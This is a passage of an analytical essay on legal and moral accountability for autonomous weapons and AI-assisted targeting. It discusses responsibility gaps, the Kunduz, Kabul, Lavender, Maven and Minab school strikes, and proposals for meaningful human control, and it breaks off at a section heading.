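The engineers who built the drone may know better than the commander why it hit the bus, but they are even harder to convict. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and an engineer may finish her work years before the war begins. Under the Rome Statute, someone who helps with a crime must also act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who hides a bad test result to win a contract does not have that purpose.

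The objection about timing is weaker when engineers update software during a war, perhaps retraining a drone on Monday for use on Tuesday. The problem of purpose remains, and the mistake is still hard to trace, because one company may have labelled the training pictures, another trained the network and a third installed it. Commanders may then have changed the settings.

Weapons reviewers might be easier to identify, because somebody has to sign the review. Gaeta suggests that the duty to review new weapons could bind individual reviewers, so that a serious failure might make them criminally responsible. She says lawyers have yet to explore this idea. Criminal responsibility would give reviewers a reason to be careful, but it might also make people reluctant to take the job.

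A minister who orders troops to use a drone that she knows will hit buses could be as guilty as the commander. More often, an official approves a purchase or demands faster strikes, and knows little about any particular attack. The Rome Statute also makes it harder to convict civilian superiors than military ones for their subordinates' crimes. A civilian superior must have known about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. An official who receives only vague summaries is unlikely to have done either.

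### The responsibility gap

If nobody in this chain is guilty, the deaths on the bus may fall into what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed for a serious wrong. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. As Gaeta summarises his argument, machines that learn from their surroundings will inevitably make mistakes that neither makers nor users can foresee, so society must either accept harm for which nobody is responsible or give up the machines and their benefits.

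Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could foresee or control.
3. Neither the programmers nor the commander can foresee or control everything that a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
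4. We cannot hold the weapon itself responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment.
5. It is therefore wrong to fight with such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the dead. He thinks the least we owe the people we kill in war is for somebody to accept responsibility for their deaths. But ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. Heller describes a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. If the soldier who fired it had no reason to suspect a fault, he is not a criminal, and few people conclude that missiles are immoral. A defender of Sparrow could answer that the missile's victims died by accident and were not wronged. That saves the premise, but the same may then be true of some people killed by autonomous weapons.

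The third premise is true if it means that nobody can foresee each strike, but it does not follow that nobody is responsible. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground cannot excuse herself by saying that she did not know which child it would bite. Similarly, a commander who launches a drone she cannot predict over a road full of buses has made a culpable choice before it selects a target. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) supports this kind of reply by treating AI as one more step in a long history of killing from further away, a step that does not "fundamentally alter the moral structure" of war.

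This answers much of Sparrow's argument, but it leaves a problem of degree, because carelessness is a lesser wrong than murder. If forty people each made a small mistake in building, testing, buying and launching the drone, we can blame each of them a little, but it may be unfair to blame any one of them for twelve deaths. That is a gap in responsibility only if the victims are owed one person who answers for everything, rather than just an honest account of who did what.

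An army could also name in advance one officer who answers for each launch, as a ship's captain answers for the ship even if she was asleep when it ran aground. This is fair if the officer accepts the role freely, receives the test results and can refuse to launch. The arrangement gives her a strong reason to be careful and can justify ending her career, but it is a poor basis for sending her to prison, because agreeing in advance to take the blame does not make someone guilty.

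### Blaming whoever is nearest

Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, worries about the opposite result, which she calls the "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish thinks the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame and so protect the system and its makers. Bo cites her work on aviation, where automated systems took over more of the flying but responsibility stayed with the pilot.

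A crash in Arizona shows how this can happen. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Crash investigators found that Uber's software could not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the company had the car's built-in emergency braking turned off whenever its own system was driving. The case is an imperfect example because the driver was also at fault.

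The officer who has 19 seconds to approve each target could end up in the same position. If a court convicts her for failing to notice the bus, her superiors may keep the pace that made the mistake likely. A strike can therefore make her a scapegoat while leaving a responsibility gap above her. To avoid making her a scapegoat, a court should ask whether she had the time, information and freedom to decide differently. If she did not, responsibility lies more with whoever designed the procedure.

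### Kunduz and Kabul

Armies rarely punish mistakes severely when people choose the targets, either. On 3 October 2015, US forces mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz for a Taliban base, and an American gunship fired on it for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing, and some of their equipment had failed. Their coordinates led to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that matched the description of their target. The charity had already given the US military the hospital's location, and its staff phoned during the attack to say what was happening.

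The US military investigated itself and published a redacted report in April 2016. It found that some of those involved had broken their rules of engagement and the law of war, but concluded that this was not a war crime because none of them knew they were attacking a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, with penalties including suspension, removal from command and letters of reprimand, but nobody faced a criminal trial. The charity wanted an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an independent body that Additional Protocol I provides for. The commission needed the consent of the American and Afghan governments and did not get it.

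The reasoning about war crimes matches the stricter standard of intent. Under the ICTY's standard, investigators would also have had to ask whether anyone recklessly ignored the risk that the building was protected.

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and many more Afghans at Kabul airport, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. A US missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake after journalists investigated.

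The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the case and blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He reported that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, but thought this was easy to miss. He found no violation of law. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one.

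These cases support Heller's view that an accountability gap should count against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap with human soldiers, who are rarely tried for mistaken strikes. Bo agrees that the gap already exists but thinks lawyers should try to close it instead of treating it as the standard. She quotes the scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can blame a different part of the process. When a weapon is autonomous, they can also blame the software.

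Investigators could at least ask both crews what they had seen and why they believed it. With an autonomous drone, they could question the commander about the launch, but there would be no crew to ask about the bus.

### What states answer for

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Additional Protocol I makes each side in a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and a state that breaks the rules may have to pay compensation. A claimant must show that someone acting for the state broke a rule of international law, but usually does not have to prove criminal intent. The state is responsible even if a soldier exceeded his orders.

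An autonomous weapon's strikes still seem to be attributable to the state whose forces use it. Gaeta considers this unquestionable, even for strikes the user did not intend. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, because a commander must still authorise the weapon's use.

According to Pacholska, the real difficulty is how the law of war treats honest mistakes. Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers break the rule of distinction when they destroy a bus that they reasonably believe is a troop carrier. If they do not, the state has no breach to answer for, even if the strike was clearly its own act. The same uncertainty applies when a drone makes the mistake.

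A claimant may have a stronger case based on what the state did before the shot. The state may have breached its obligations by skipping the legal review, failing to train its commanders or neglecting a feasible precaution. A commander who did not understand her drone is hard to convict, but her ignorance may be good evidence against the state that gave her the drone. The state can also be responsible for fielding a private company's bad code without a proper review, though it is not automatically responsible for the code itself.

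Even a strong claim may fail for lack of proof. The victims' families are unlikely to know which software the drone was running, and the army can keep it secret. Parliaments may not know either. Malik and colleagues examined six parliamentary oversight bodies, including those of Britain, Germany and the United States, and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive a report on a particular autonomous cyber operation. Their study concerns cyber weapons, but secrecy can also hinder oversight of drones.

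The families also need a court, and victims often have none to go to even when everybody knows who fired. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and both sides must have accepted its jurisdiction. A foreign state can usually claim immunity in another country's courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) identifies another part of the problem, arguing that autonomous weapons will leave victims without a remedy because nobody can show who made the decision to kill.

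Compensation therefore depends heavily on politics. After Kunduz, the US military paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, as condolence rather than legal compensation. The families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, whose government was willing and able to bring a case, received far more. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $300,000 for each victim who had been earning a wage and $150,000 for each of the others, without admitting legal liability.

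### War torts

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) starts from the same gap in criminal law. If nobody intended a violation or acted recklessly, no individual is directly liable for it. Crootof proposes borrowing from tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause. A factory owner may have to compensate an injured neighbour without being a criminal. Similarly, a state would have to pay for serious violations of humanitarian law by its autonomous weapons, without anyone having to prove that a particular person was at fault.

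Under this scheme, victims would receive money without waiting for a conviction that may never come, and armies would have a financial reason to prevent mistakes. Larger payments would give them a stronger reason. If a type of drone wrongly kills two civilians in every 100 launches, an army that pays $6,000 per death would pay an average of $120 per launch, and a safeguard that halved the deaths would save it $60 per launch. At $150,000 per death, the same safeguard would save $1,500 per launch, which might pay for a person to watch the video.

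If this liability applied only to autonomous weapons, an army might choose a cruder bomb that killed more civilians because it would not have to pay for the deaths. In a later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), Crootof avoids this problem by extending the scheme to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. That is fairer to the victims, who suffer equally either way, but it makes the scheme much more expensive for the states that would have to agree to it.

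A rich state might also treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. War torts would therefore be a poor replacement for criminal law. A commander who deliberately has the bus hit should go to prison even if her government has already paid the families.

### What an investigator would need

Criminal courts and compensation schemes can do little unless someone first finds out what happened. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of the most serious violations and either try them or hand them over to another state that will. States must also act to stop lesser violations. The treaties don't prescribe a method, but Bo and colleagues describe wide agreement that investigations should be independent, impartial, prompt and effective.

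In practice, armies mostly investigate themselves. Many assess the damage after every strike, which could reveal that a drone had hit a bus, and some also hold safety inquiries into technical failures. Critics complain that investigators too often call a strike a regrettable accident, and that they miss patterns because they treat each case separately. Missing a pattern could be especially dangerous when many drones share the same software.

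Britain has argued that autonomous weapons might improve accountability if they record what they do, and that there should be an auditable trail of who decided to field a system and how they assessed its suitability. But recordings may not explain why an opaque system made a mistake, so Bo and colleagues suggest that states consider opacity when they review a weapon, before anyone has to investigate a mistake.

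No treaty lists what the logs must contain, but the legal tests imply much of it. To establish what the drone did, investigators would need the software version, the target profile, the sensor readings before the strike, and the score that triggered it. They would also need records of the times the drone did not fire, because these might show that it had nearly fired on a bus the day before.

To judge the commander's state of mind, investigators would need to know who activated the drone, for what area and how long, and what she expected to find there. The log of the strike should include the test results and warnings she had received, since these may show whether she was reckless or did not know the risk. If someone could have stopped the strike, the log should also record what was on that person's screen, how many seconds they had, and whether the radio link was working. Records of retraining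 and legal reviews would help investigators trace a mistake to the people who built or approved the software.

A drone that destroys itself in the strike may destroy its log too, so it would have to transmit the data beforehand, which jamming can prevent. The launch records can stay on the ground. The army controls whatever records survive and may refuse to show them to outsiders. States could agree to deposit a sealed copy of each log with an independent body, which would open it only after an allegation of unlawful killing. That would make the evidence harder to alter, but someone other than the army would still need the power to open the copy.

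## Machine-suggested targets in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Software helped armies find targets in recent wars in Gaza, Somalia, Syria and Iran, but people ordered the strikes. These cases show how effective human approval was as a safeguard in actual strikes, but they cannot show how well a fully autonomous weapon would choose a target, because the programs were decision-support systems. The armies have kept most of their records secret, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous officers and leaked findings.

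### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reported six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a program called Lavender, used in the first weeks of the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of October 2023. The program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an allied group. It was trained on data about known members and searched for people with similar traits, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones. The army decided what score was high enough to make someone a target. At its longest, the list of targets had about 37,000 names.

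According to these officers, the army approved using the list about two weeks into the war. It had checked a sample by hand and found that about 90% of the people in it belonged to one of the groups. After that, nobody had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had picked a particular man. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one officer says that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man.

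At that pace, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending ten minutes on each name would have taken about 770 shifts. If one name in ten was wrong across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police, civil-defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a fighter's name. Checking that the target was male would catch few of these mistakes, because most of the people in these groups who might be mistaken for fighters are men.

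The 10% figure may also be too low. It came from a sample, and the officers said that the army changed the qualifying score when it wanted more targets. A lower score would probably include more people who were not militants. The sample also tested whether people belonged to a group, but someone who works for Hamas without being a fighter is normally a civilian under the law.

The officers also said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior militant, and more than 100 for a few senior commanders. They said it often bombed the men at home with their families, because another program detected when they arrived. A limit on civilian deaths could be a useful safeguard if a commander still had to judge whether killing the particular target justified the deaths expected from each strike. If being under the limit is enough for approval, nobody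 makes that judgment.

Nover noted in *Israel’s lethal AI* that Israel did not deny that Lavender existed. But in a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the army said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". The army described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful.

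If analysts did this, their approvals were more than nominal. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the officers were unnamed and that nobody had verified their claims. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since an army can require an independent check and its officers can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The denial that AI identifies militants is harder to accept. In a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, the head of data science at Israel's signals intelligence unit had described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members who resembled known ones. He added that people made the final decisions.

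Later reporting supports the claim about civilian deaths. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. In earlier conflicts the limit had usually been much lower. The newspaper also found that the army often used phone activity across a neighbourhood to estimate how many people were in a building, without watching the building. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. No public inquiry has established how many people the army killed because Lavender had marked them.

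If the officers' account is accurate, the army failed at identifying targets and at weighing the harm to others, more because of haste and policy than because the system was opaque. Lavender's scores may have been hard to explain, but officers could have looked at the intelligence on each man, and the army did not require them to.

An army could set the same limits on civilian deaths and bomb the same houses without AI, but compiling a list of tens of thousands of junior suspects would have been much harder. The officers said that in earlier wars the army had targeted only senior commanders this way, and only after long checks. Progressive Hub recounts that the commander of the signals intelligence unit had complained in a book of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Lavender could speed up only the finding, and the army sped up approval by asking officers to do less checking.

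### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to develop software that recognises people and vehicles in drone video. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines video, satellite images, radar and text reports in one program, which staff use to plan strikes.

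In December 2017, the software arrived at an airbase in Somalia that American special forces used in their campaign against the Islamist group al-Shabaab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept, compared the two years before the software's arrival with the two years after. US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79.

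The larger number of strikes accounts for most of that increase. The minimum estimate of civilian deaths per strike averaged about 0.39 before Maven arrived and 0.52 afterwards. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 or so are few enough that one or two unusually deadly strikes could explain them.

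The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, so commanders there no longer had to be nearly certain that no civilian would be hurt. Later that year he replaced the rules elsewhere with looser ones. Even without new software, one would expect looser rules to lead to more strikes, and probably to more deaths per strike.

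The two causes are very hard to separate because the looser rules were in force for about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. The military has also kept secret which strikes used Maven, so nobody outside can compare those strikes with the rest. Measuring the software's effect would require comparing strikes with and without it, under the same rules and against similar targets.

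Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, which is a fair reply to people who say that AI has already made American strikes more precise. But the figures can't show that Maven increased the harm either, and the looser rules might have hidden an improvement. American forces could also make serious mistakes in Somalia without Maven. In September 2016, more than a year before the software arrived, a US strike killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

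The totals also don't show which legal task went wrong. A civilian may have died because someone mistook him for a fighter, or because a commander expected his death and accepted it. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's introduction, said that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. His remark suggests that policy mattered a great deal, but he was describing the campaign as a whole.

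### A van in Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from work at an olive press. According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected their vehicle, which the people watching the video had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

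The software correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody still had to decide whether the people in it were fighters. If Barakat's account is true, that judgement was wrong. The commander had little time, and a vehicle driving near a raid at night may well look threatening. But detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside, and it is dangerous to treat an alert that something is there as a reason to think it is hostile.

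The people on duty had not spotted the van, so without Maven the men might have got home, although a sharp-eyed analyst could have spotted it with the same result. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After the American broadcaster NPR reported on the case, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

### How a school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab by mistake. The building had once been inside a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, described by Air Force Times, shows that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and had been online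 for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

American records still described the building as a naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note about it. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note never reached the people who needed it because the military's systems were not connected. Few others were likely to correct the record. The New York Times (2026) reports that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries.

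As war approached, the military added hundreds of locations to its lists of possible targets, and some of the intelligence was years old, Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reported. The program staff used to prepare targets contained alerts to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored these alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, then worked out the coordinates from the old data, Middle East Eye reported.

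Maven's contribution is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the military used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. According to The Decoder, the version in use included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times wrote that Claude does not create targets directly, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive role. Maven may have recommended the school, or it may just have passed on an entry that somebody had made years before.

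Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation drew on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Staff trusted the targeting system to do work that used to take human analysts hours. AI was one of several causes in the findings, although the headline mentions no others.

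The cuts had reduced the office that was supposed to protect civilians. Lawfare says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved to dismantle much of what the military had built to reduce civilian harm. It wanted investigators to ask whether this helped to cause the strike. Civilian-harm specialists could have compared the target with a current list of places not to attack. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a review of the school.

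The missiles hit between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m. on a school day. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that UN investigators found seven points of impact across the school and the naval base next to it. One missile hit the lower floor of the school, and shortly afterwards another hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The investigators counted at least 156 dead, while Iranian state media said 168. About 120 of the dead were children.

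### Whether the software was to blame

The attackers failed first at the legal task of identifying the target. They then had no basis for the next task, weighing civilian lives against military value, because a commander who thinks a school is a naval facility has no reason to consider the children inside. Nobody called off the attack either. The attackers used Tomahawk cruise missiles, and there is no sign that anyone watched the school closely enough to notice pupils.

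Bad data best explains the mistake, followed closely by policy. Opacity explains little, since the fatal error was an ordinary label that anyone could read. Semafor points out that reviewers who saw only old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. More time might not have changed their decision. They needed to compare the old photograph with a recent one, which showed the wall and a separate entrance.

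Speed probably made such a comparison less likely but did not rule it out. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but about 21 people working one eight-hour shift could have checked them all at ten minutes each. The military could also have started checking long before the war, since officials had been developing targets in Iran for years.

The United States made a very similar mistake in 1999, without this kind of AI. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement office but got its location wrong. The databases meant for catching such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address, which it had left three years earlier. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target before the strike, but it went ahead.

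The comparison shows that old data and a lost warning are enough to cause such a disaster, but it does not rule out that Maven contributed. Staff may have trusted the label more because it appeared in a modern system alongside fresh data, and a program that prepares targets in minutes leaves fewer chances to question them. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026) notes that US forces struck more than 13,660 targets in the war. If the school had been the only mistake, the error rate would have been below 0.01%, even though at least 156 people died.

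Software might also have prevented the strike. A program that compared images from 2013 and 2026 could have flagged the new wall, and a search for schools near each target could have found the website. Both tasks are easier than deciding whether a man is a fighter. The military had tools to collect and combine information quickly, but it apparently did not require a current check before firing.

### How the UN mission reasoned about intent

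A UN fact-finding mission on Iran, made up of three independent experts, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It published its findings on 17 September 2026 in report A/HRC/63/61. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report does not bind any court or government.

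The missiles struck the centre of the school, so the mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact and had not been hit by accident by missiles that missed the naval base. It also found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. The attackers had therefore aimed at a civilian building, regardless of what they believed it to be.

The mission then decided that failing to update the intelligence and check the building went "beyond mere negligence". It wrote that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly, in a passage quoted in Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The mission counted recklessness as acting "wilfully", as quoted in *UN Report* (2026), a news article by Kyle Anzalone.

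The finding about aim is convincing, but it does not help prove intent, because officers who believed the building belonged to the navy would also have aimed at its centre. Intent depends on whether they were aware of the risk, and a failure to check does not show that they were.

If true, CNN's account of the ignored alerts would be better evidence. An official who dismisses a warning that intelligence is years old knows that the intelligence may be wrong. But if the same warning appeared beside hundreds of targets, the official could be almost sure that some were mistaken without having a particular reason to doubt this one. Reuters adds that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not verify it well enough. Other accounts of the strike mention only the outdated label, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the Reuters claim.

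Lawyers disagree about whether the mission made its case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects its reasoning but says the United States undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission needed to say more to be convincing. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) had also treated reckless violations as war crimes. Recklessness would have been enough for the tribunal that tried Stanislav Galić, but probably not for the International Criminal Court.

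Boothby (2026), the former Royal Air Force lawyer, takes a narrower view in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*. He writes that the strike appears to have broken the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects, but that it would be a war crime only if someone had intentionally directed it at them with the required knowledge. Calling the strike an attack on civilians and civilian objects seems more natural than calling it "indiscriminate", because the missiles hit the one building somebody had aimed them at.

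The White House dismissed the report, and a spokesperson said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. President Trump had at first blamed Iran for the strike, then said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. That may well be true, but it does not rebut the mission's charge of recklessness.

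The mission wrote that "the US" was aware of the risk, but a criminal court would have to establish what a particular defendant knew. The analyst knew in 2019 that the building had changed, but did not order the strike. The officers who prepared the coordinates may have seen only the old label, and whoever ignored the alerts may have known that the data was old without knowing that there was a school. A prosecutor could not combine what each of them knew to convict any one of them.

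The Pentagon's investigators are best placed to find out whether one person knew enough. A general from outside Central Command has led their inquiry since March, and they have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still had not released them when the UN mission published its report in September.

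## Rules meant to keep the decision human

A rule meant to keep the decision human has to specify what the person must know and be able to do. Requiring a person to approve every strike would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because people ordered it. Campaigners want "meaningful human control", but people disagree about what makes control meaningful.

### Three accounts of control

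In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. First, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would hold fire because a school bus had stopped beside the target, her weapon must hold fire too. Second, someone must be able to trace the system's actions back to at least one person who understood what it could do and knew that others might rightly blame her for its actions. Neither condition requires anyone to press a button for each shot.

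A ship's close-in gun can meet both conditions on the open sea. The crew want it to stop missiles and spare friendly aircraft, and speed and course are usually enough to tell the two apart. A trained officer also knows the gun's weaknesses. Even so, in February 1991 the Phalanx gun on the USS Jarrett, set to find targets automatically, fired at a cloud of decoy metal strips released by the battleship USS Missouri. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

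A drone that searches a town for military trucks would probably fail the first condition. Its commander has reason to spare a truck in which a family is fleeing, but the drone may have no way to detect the family. The drone could still meet the second condition, because its strike traces back to the commander if she knew about this weakness and launched the drone anyway.

The two conditions usefully distinguish a weapon that fails to respond to the relevant reasons from one that nobody is responsible for. They would be hard to apply as law, though, because somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably the weapon must respond to them.

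Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who has studied how armed forces choose targets, thinks the debate concentrates too much on the person who fires. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes pilots who drop satellite-guided bombs on coordinates that others have prepared. A pilot may see only cloud, and he relies on colleagues who have already identified the target and estimated the civilian harm. If control required him to judge all this himself, he would not have it, even though his bomb is not autonomous. Ekelhof therefore looks for control in the whole targeting process, from the commander's first instructions to the assessment of the damage.

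On her account, the crew's control over the close-in gun includes the tests the gun passed and the captain's orders on when to use automatic mode. Planners might also spend a week studying the town and marking every school and clinic before anyone launches the drone. But none of them can check the truck the drone finds on the day.

Ekelhof is right that many people in an army share control over a strike, and a rule that ignored this would be unrealistic. But the analysts, planners and commanders involved in the Minab strike could each assume that somebody else had checked the building. A rule based on Ekelhof's view would therefore have to name the person responsible for each check.

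The American standard is in Directive 3000.09, a 2012 Pentagon policy revised in January 2023. Autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

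The directive does not define "appropriate", but some of its other requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in an emergency.

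The close-in gun does not need the senior officials' approval, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. The drone would need approval and might well get it, since the directive does not forbid searching a town. A commander could argue that she exercised appropriate judgment when she chose the town and the hour. The phrase may work inside one department, where officials can ask each other what it means, but another country would learn very little from it about what American forces will not do.

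### The ICRC's bans and limits

The ICRC wants a treaty with much more specific rules. It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all the others.

| Proposed rule | Task it mainly protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain | Identifying the target and weighing harm | How predictable is predictable enough |
| Ban weapons designed or used to target people | Identifying fighters and sparing those who surrender | People inside vehicles and ships |
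| Allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks | Identifying the target | Who is next to the tank |
| Limit how long and over what area the weapon operates | Weighing harm before the assessment goes out of date | The number of hours or kilometres |
| Limit the scale, including the number of strikes | Weighing the harm of the whole operation | Several commanders launching weapons at once |
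| Allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Weighing harm | How sure the user must be, and for how long |
| Let a person supervise, intervene and switch the weapon off | Holding fire when things change | What happens when supervision is not "feasible" |

The close-in gun would pass all of these tests on an empty sea, but the drone in the town would fail at least one. The ICRC argues that armies already observe most of the limits, so a treaty would mainly stop them from abandoning current practice. It also points out that states banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had fielded them, which made the ban easier to keep.

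The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents a person. The phrase "presence, proximity or contact" comes from the mine ban treaty. The ICRC also fears that police forces will acquire such weapons if armies develop them. Its text would forbid developing them "in all circumstances", which would indirectly protect people from police robots.

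But the ban would not cover weapons aimed at objects, so it would not protect everyone who surrenders. An anti-tank drone that recognises only the tank, for example, could kill a crew who had climbed out to surrender. A human supervisor who was watching and had time to act might save them.

Restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would also put governments at a disadvantage in civil wars. Rebels often travel in ordinary pickup trucks, which the government could not attack with these weapons, while rebels could still use them against the government's tanks and radars. The reason for the restriction is that a rebel's pickup is hard to distinguish from a farmer's.

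The rules give the least direct protection to the fourth task, answering for the result. Someone who can explain a weapon and has limited its use is easier to question afterwards, but the ICRC left accountability out of its legal analysis.

The largest omission is decision-support systems, which the ICRC also put outside the scope of its paper. None of the proposed rules would have applied to Lavender or Maven, because people ordered the strikes. An army could follow every limit in the table and still let an officer approve a bombing after 20 seconds. The ICRC has discussed such software elsewhere, and one treaty doesn't have to solve every problem. But this treaty would not cover the best-documented failures of human judgement in recent wars, which involved people approving targets.

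### What the UN experts agreed

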